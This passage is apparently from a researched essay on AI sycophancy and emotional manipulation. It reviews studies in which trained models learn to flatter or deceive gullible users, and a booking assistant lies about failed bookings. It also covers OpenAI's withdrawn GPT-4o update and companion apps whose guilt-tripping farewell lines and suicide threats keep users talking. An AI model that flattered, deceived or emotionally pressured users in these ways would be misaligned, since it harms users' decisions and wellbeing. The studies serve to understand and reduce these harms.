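A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would not have won more approval by doing this. Suppose, to simplify, that the gullible 2% of users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sensible advice. A model that treats all users the same does best by giving sensible advice, which pleases 98% of them. To please the other 2% as well, it has to be able to recognise them.

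The model would have to recognise gullible users rather well. Other users outnumber them by 49 to 1, so on these assumptions the model benefits from treating someone as gullible only if the clue it relies on is more than 49 times as common among gullible users as among the rest. The descriptions in the experiment made gullible users easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds even when the model isn't told that these users are gullible, but the groups must still differ in some way that the model can detect, and real people may be harder to sort.

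The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four filtering methods was clearly best. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

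Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as before training, presumably because the test questions don't seem to come from gullible people. To find the problem, evaluators would also have to vary the kind of person who seems to be asking.

No real people took part in the study, partly because of the cost and the ethics of training a model to encourage their bad habits. It shows that a model can learn to target users if a few of them reward it for doing so, but not how many real users would reward it.

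### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened to real users in April 2025, though there is no evidence of targeting. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

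The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, and the launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update largely because a small trial suggested that users liked it. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since a sycophantic model will tend to score well on measures of user approval.

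GPT-4o's sycophancy looks mostly like a problem with the reward used in training. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update made the model better at understanding people. But the update also changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

### What models do with knowledge about the user

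Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test the effect of memory. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Forum users had blamed the person asking in all ten, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

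The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a "memory profile" that summarised what the conversations revealed about the student.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
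| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The increases for Gemini and Claude are very large, but insight may not explain them. The two models tested for this were no more sycophantic with students whose personalities they had described more accurately. Three models also became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic after conversations unrelated to the student. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which a model might treat as a hint to be nice.

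Jain and colleagues got a different result for politics. They asked two models to explain one possible policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, without stating any opinion, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their views. Giving the models a student's conversations didn't significantly change these ratings overall, but students rated the explanations as closer to their views when the model had inferred their politics correctly. A "very accurate" picture of a student's politics, compared with none, raised the rating by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

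We would expect this from the quarrel example, since the students hadn't stated a view and the model could only match one it had inferred. But the effect is fairly small, and students who rated generously might have given high marks to both the model's accuracy and its explanations. It's also debatable whether this is sycophancy, because telling a conservative about a conservative policy is flattery only if the model sacrifices accuracy or leaves out something she ought to hear.

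Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

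The profile therefore had to fit the person, which supports the insight view. But the messages already contained the claims, so the profile can't have worked just by revealing what the person thought. It may have made the claims seem more reasonable coming from that person, or suggested how they would react to being contradicted.

There is some evidence that the expected reaction matters. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from people who seemed open to it. (The grading model took openness into account when deciding whether agreement was appropriate, so part of this gap may come from the scoring.)

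Personal conversation seems to make a model more sycophantic even when it isn't about the user. Adding a long conversation about somebody else's life raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, while an equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points.

### Warmer models with the same insight

If insight causes sycophancy, sycophancy shouldn't rise much when a model's insight stays the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) come close to testing this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the edited conversations.

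The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on factual and medical questions, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap grew to 11 points. The researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. Most of the warm models still did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

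This training was not meant to teach the models to understand people better, yet it made them considerably more sycophantic. Insight may still affect which users get the worst answers. When users said they were sad, the warm models were 11.9 points less accurate than the originals, while anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. A model has to recognise sadness to respond to it, but the original models could presumably do that too, so the training seems to have changed how the models responded to sadness once they recognised it.

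A developer can also encourage sycophancy by accident when it uses a second model to grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. The copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than the others, a modest effect that came entirely from the reward.

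### Seeing when someone needs correcting

A model that understands people can also recognise those who want the truth. Suppose a quarter of users are keener on correct answers than the woman who quarrelled with her sister, and approve of them with probability 0.8. A model that always guesses people's views correctly earns 0.7 by flattering everyone. Being honest with everyone earns

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65,

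so a model that can't tell the two kinds of user apart will flatter them all. If it learns to recognise the users who like being corrected, it will do better by being honest with them. More insight then means *less* flattery, with the same reward.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn individual users' preferences, because averaging everyone's ratings produces a model suited to an average user who may not exist. Gârbacea thinks developers could manage the risk of manipulation by keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Personalisation would help people who want to hear that they're wrong, but it would do less for those who prefer flattery, who may need correcting more.

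Knowing about a person can also show a model why that person's plan is a bad idea. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it supported what the user wanted to do without first raising critical missing information. On average, 15.5% of replies were sycophantic when the models knew nothing about the person, and 4.7% were when the models had personal facts in memory.

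This seems to contradict the other studies of memory, but some of the difference comes from how the studies define sycophancy. A model that knows about a user's heart condition can mention it before she starts training for a marathon, and this study counts that in the model's favour. Jain and colleagues tested whether models would tell people they had behaved badly, and a profile of someone's habits and interests has little bearing on that.

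But memory also raised the share of replies with invented details from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, depending on the model. Litvak and Liu reduced this by also giving the model a list of the kinds of facts it might not know, such as the person's health, deadlines and dependants. The list alone cut sycophancy to 4.5%, and the list and memory together cut it to 2.3%.

One of the invented people, a cancer survivor, asked for help with a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing vaccines. Given only the memory, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer but still wrote the letter. When it also had the list, it held off and asked about his oncologist. So the information a model has about a person may matter less than whether it takes into account how much is missing.

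Comparisons between models also suggest that a model that understands people better is not necessarily more sycophantic. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, which is far more capable and probably understands people better. Even without a profile, the rates for the 14 models ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. A model's training therefore seems to affect sycophancy much more than the information it has about its user.

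The low rates suggest that training against flattery has had some success, although the study didn't test what caused them. Companies have released newer models since. A model could also have a very low average rate and still flatter 2% of its users.

### What flattery does to people who want advice

Sycophancy seems most likely to do harm in personal advice, because people often ask for advice when they want an outside opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on such questions. In the version published in *Science* (2026), the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

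The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

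| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Both experiments compare flattery with advice that withheld endorsement, so some of the difference may be because the second kind of advice made people feel worse about what they'd done. It's also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Even so, one conversation changed how people judged their own behaviour, and the effect was much the same whatever their personality or attitude to AI.

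Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. This supports the idea that people rate agreement highly, at least in advice about quarrels, and fits Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement on moral questions. It also gives companies a commercial reason to leave some flattery in their chatbots.

The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues think this may be part of why people became less willing to make amends. More insight would probably help if the model used it to explain how the quarrel looked to the other person. The claim that insight makes models sycophantic is plausible only for insight into what a particular user wants to hear, which is a different skill from understanding people in general.

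### Is unintended flattery manipulation?

OpenAI apparently didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter people or fuel their anger. On accounts that require an intention, such as Noggle's, the April update was a defective product rather than manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't require an intention. Flattery could meet it by exploiting people's wish to be right and making their decisions worse, as it seems to have done in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Klenk's idea of manipulation as negligence also fits quite well if the developer aims to make people feel satisfied, since thumbs-up ratings don't show whether people had good reason to feel that way.

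The model itself might have the intention, if planning how to influence someone is enough. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write down its reasoning before replying to gullible users. The reasoning almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as for the user's own good, and quite often treated deceiving the user as acceptable for that purpose. This is weak evidence of a plan, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

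Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, avoid the problem by counting manipulative behaviour whether or not anyone designed it. They showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. People readily noticed unsupported agreement, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot politeness. Flattery can therefore be hidden influence in practice even if nobody tried to hide it.

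Whether anyone intended the flattery makes little difference to someone deciding whether to make up with her sister. It matters more for judging the company. If a developer learned that its ratings were producing flattery and kept using them because flattered users came back, it could no longer call the flattery unintended.

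## Whether emotional skill leads to emotional manipulation

Emotional manipulation, which works through feelings such as guilt, loneliness or attachment, is the last of the three risks that Chen and colleagues expect psychological insight to increase. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer people an artificial friend or partner to talk to, are the natural place to look for it. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras, so they benefit when users keep coming back and have long conversations.

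On one view, emotional skill itself creates a risk of manipulation. A model that notices a user is lonely and answers warmly will make her fond of it, and that fondness can lead her to keep talking or buy an upgrade. Nobody has to plan this, because if a company rewards its model for long conversations, training will tend to reinforce whatever prolongs them.

On the other view, most emotional skill is simply part of helping someone well. A woman who can't sleep after a row with her brother may want comfort first and then someone to think it through with, and a model can't offer either unless it recognises how upset she is. People who hold this view think it is inaccurate to call such warmth manipulation.

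Both could be true, since the same skill can serve either purpose. The disagreement is about how companies' products use it, and whether manipulating people's feelings takes much skill.

### Trying to say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The rate was higher in longer conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can reply before they do.

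The researchers tested how six popular apps use that chance. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". No real users took part in this step, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged which were manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

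De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a plain goodbye or a manipulative line. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read the lines and rated their intention to stop using an app that used them.

| Tactic | Line tested | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
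|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
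| Guilt about neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.)

All five lines kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, with people sending 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the plain goodbye. Their questionnaire answers suggest they stayed out of curiosity. The other lines seem to have worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects. Guilt didn't either, perhaps because people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

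The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person replied politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Users' resentment gives companies a reason to drop the crudest lines. The needy and grabbing replies made people much more likely to say they would quit, and one participant on Reddit compared the chatbot to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. But the most effective line did not hurt the imaginary company, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

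The comparison with a plain goodbye probably exaggerates how much the emotional content mattered, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while each of the other lines invites an answer. Nobody tested an innocent question such as "What are you up to tonight?", which might also have kept people talking for a minute.

### How much skill does clinging take?

These tactics require very little insight into the user. The apps used them after four exchanges, and in the experiments everyone in a group saw the same message. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Soap operas have used cliffhangers for decades without knowing anything about individual viewers.

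De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had asked for the replies or the replies had emerged from training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the grabbing may have been part of a character's role.

The results for Flourish suggest that clinging is avoidable, and perhaps that financial incentives matter, since it was the only one of the six apps that didn't sell premium extras. But one app is weak evidence, and Chai had the lowest rate of clinging among the other five even though it both carried advertising and sold extras.

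Appeals to guilt may be more effective in a long relationship. Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The threat is emotional blackmail by any ordinary standard and much worse than a cliffhanger, though a study this small can't show how common such threats are.

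### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but attachment takes longer to form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Gausen describes the trial for the institute in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Gausen defines relationship-seeking as a model's ability to write in ways that encourage users to treat it as a social partner, such as by mirroring their emotions.

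Every participant used the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied its manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Adding the full vector (a setting of +1) made the model chatty and led it to express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it (−1) made the model formal and tool-like. Each participant got one of five settings from −1 to +1.

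The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | The gap stayed much the same |
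| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

People also liked the relationship-seeking models more, by 5.4 points. But they liked the most intense setting less than a moderate one, and became less attached to it. Attachment peaked at around +0.5. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the setting that attached people most. (Turning the setting up also made the model more sycophantic, as training for warmth did in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.)

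Despite this attachment, people with relationship-seeking models were not measurably less depressed, anxious or lonely after four weeks than people with tool-like ones, although they felt slightly better straight after each conversation. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Gausen suggests that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something that did them more good.

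The results on memory are the most telling evidence on the claim about psychological insight. A model with memory has far more information about its user, and participants clearly noticed when their model had it. But memory didn't make the model more likeable or engaging, and it had little effect on most other outcomes. Among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions still felt it was more personalised. So over four weeks, an affectionate manner did much more to make people attached to the model than information about them did.

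### Wanting more and enjoying less

People usually want things because they enjoy them, but researchers who study addiction treat wanting and liking as separate processes. For example, a gambler can feel increasingly drawn to a machine that he enjoys less and less. Something other than enjoyment must be making him go back, which is why Kirk and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a sign of dependence.

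The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since most marriages lose their early excitement while the attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that a good marriage benefits the people in it, whereas their participants felt less understood over the weeks and were no healthier at the end.

That is a fair answer, but the evidence is weaker than a summary suggests. Gausen says that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". The trial measured what people intended to do, not whether they did it. People with relationship-seeking models enjoyed them less than at the start, but in the last week they still found them more engaging than other participants found the tool-like ones.

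Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their enjoyment and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. This sounds alarming, but about 41% of all participants liked it less over time and 68% wanted it more. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share showing both would be about

0.41 × 0.68 ≈ 28%.

The pattern was, if anything, rarer than chance would produce. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a tool-like one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model instead of politics with a tool-like one, about one more did.

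Participants' behavior at the end is harder to interpret. The researchers told them that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Although it took up their own time, 44% said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but they were also frequent with the coldest one. Overall, the two kinds of model didn't clearly differ.

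Dependence in this sense is also very different from addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies don't establish either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Use becomes problematic when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other things, or carry on despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance isn't a disorder in itself. Kirk and colleagues couldn't have observed a loss of control, because they set the timetable and paid people to keep to it.

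Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company updates their chatbot companion's personality. A company that can cause grief this way has considerable power over those users, whether or not a psychologist would call them addicted.

### Evidence that chatbots comfort people

Part of the case for emotional skill comes from users' own reports. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported being lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Some also described therapeutic relief. But these students had chosen to use Replika, and a survey of users can't show how they would have felt without it.

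In earlier research, De Freitas, the same two co-authors and Stefano Puntoni concluded that AI companions can also help people by relieving loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day, but the study lasted only a week. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the lift in mood from relationship-seeking models faded over the month.

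The two sets of results are compatible. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so they would have missed any benefit that both provided. Their participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably weren't lonely to begin with. They also used a general-purpose model, so their results provide little evidence about chatbots trained for therapy, which can follow a treatment plan that is meant to end. For a lonely person, the useful comparison is between talking to a chatbot and whatever else she might do with those fifteen minutes, such as ringing a friend.

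### Three things a chatbot might say

Imagine a woman who talks to a companion app most evenings. She has just lost her job, and the chatbot replies, "That sounds hard."

When a chatbot says "That sounds hard" to a woman who has lost her job, it neither tricks nor pressures her, because losing a job is hard and sympathy is a fitting response. On the hidden-influence view, this could still be manipulation if the company had secretly tuned the chatbot's sympathy to make her sessions longer. Gorin's idea that manipulation fails to track reasons suggests testing whether the chatbot's sympathy depends on how serious the situation is. If it also says "That sounds hard" to a man who waited four minutes for a coffee, she can't judge from its sympathy how serious her situation is. A model that reads emotion well should pass this test more easily, so here more skill makes manipulation less likely.

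Later she says she is going to bed, and the chatbot asks, "You're leaving already?"

The hidden-influence view gives little basis for objecting to this, because she can see that the question is an attempt to keep her. The trickery account gives a stronger basis, because the question invites her to feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong by going to bed. The pressure is slight if the question comes once, but if it follows every goodbye it becomes the nagging in reply (f). The question also exploits a habit of politeness that makes sense with people but serves no purpose with software, so El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could cover it too.

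In the experiment, people stayed about 27 seconds longer after this question than after a plain goodbye, which falls far short of the significant harm that the EU's ban requires. China's draft rules fit the problem better because they bar designing services to foster dependence.

If a friend asked the same thing, most people would find it affectionate. The difference is that the friend would be sorry to see her go and wouldn't be earning money from each extra minute.

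### Can a chatbot that misses nobody say "I missed you"?

After three days away, she opens the app and reads, "I missed you."

Whether a language model could feel anything is a difficult question, but this line is probably false whatever the answer. An ordinary chatbot does no work on a conversation between messages. While she was away, nothing was running that could have noticed her absence, let alone minded it. (An assistant that runs continuously in the background would be a harder case.)

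A false statement isn't always deception, because deception has to be deliberate. When a shoe shop emails "We miss you!", hardly anyone believes it. Someone who had asked a chatbot to play a lovesick sailor would take "I miss you" as part of the story.

People may take an AI's claims to have feelings more seriously when they come from a companion they talk to every day. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no clear effect. Most participants still didn't believe AI was conscious, and the models differed in many ways besides their claims to have feelings. Even so, hearing such claims daily probably persuades some people.

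Whether anyone deceives her depends on why the model says the line. If the developer put it in the system prompt, knowing it was false and hoping users would believe it, the developer deceives her. If the model learned the phrase from novels and text messages, she may end up with the same false belief without anyone intending it. Klenk would probably still call it manipulation if the company aims to bring her back and doesn't care whether its methods give her a good reason to return.

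The line can also work on someone who doesn't believe it. Many participants in the farewell experiment were polite to the chatbot even though they knew it was an AI, so reminding her that it is a machine may not protect her much. The trickery account can still explain what is wrong, because guilt about neglecting something that was never lonely is misplaced even if she understands the software well.

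A developer could make a chatbot warm without having it claim feelings. For example, it could greet a returning user with "Welcome back. How did the interview go?", though the model would have to remember the interview.
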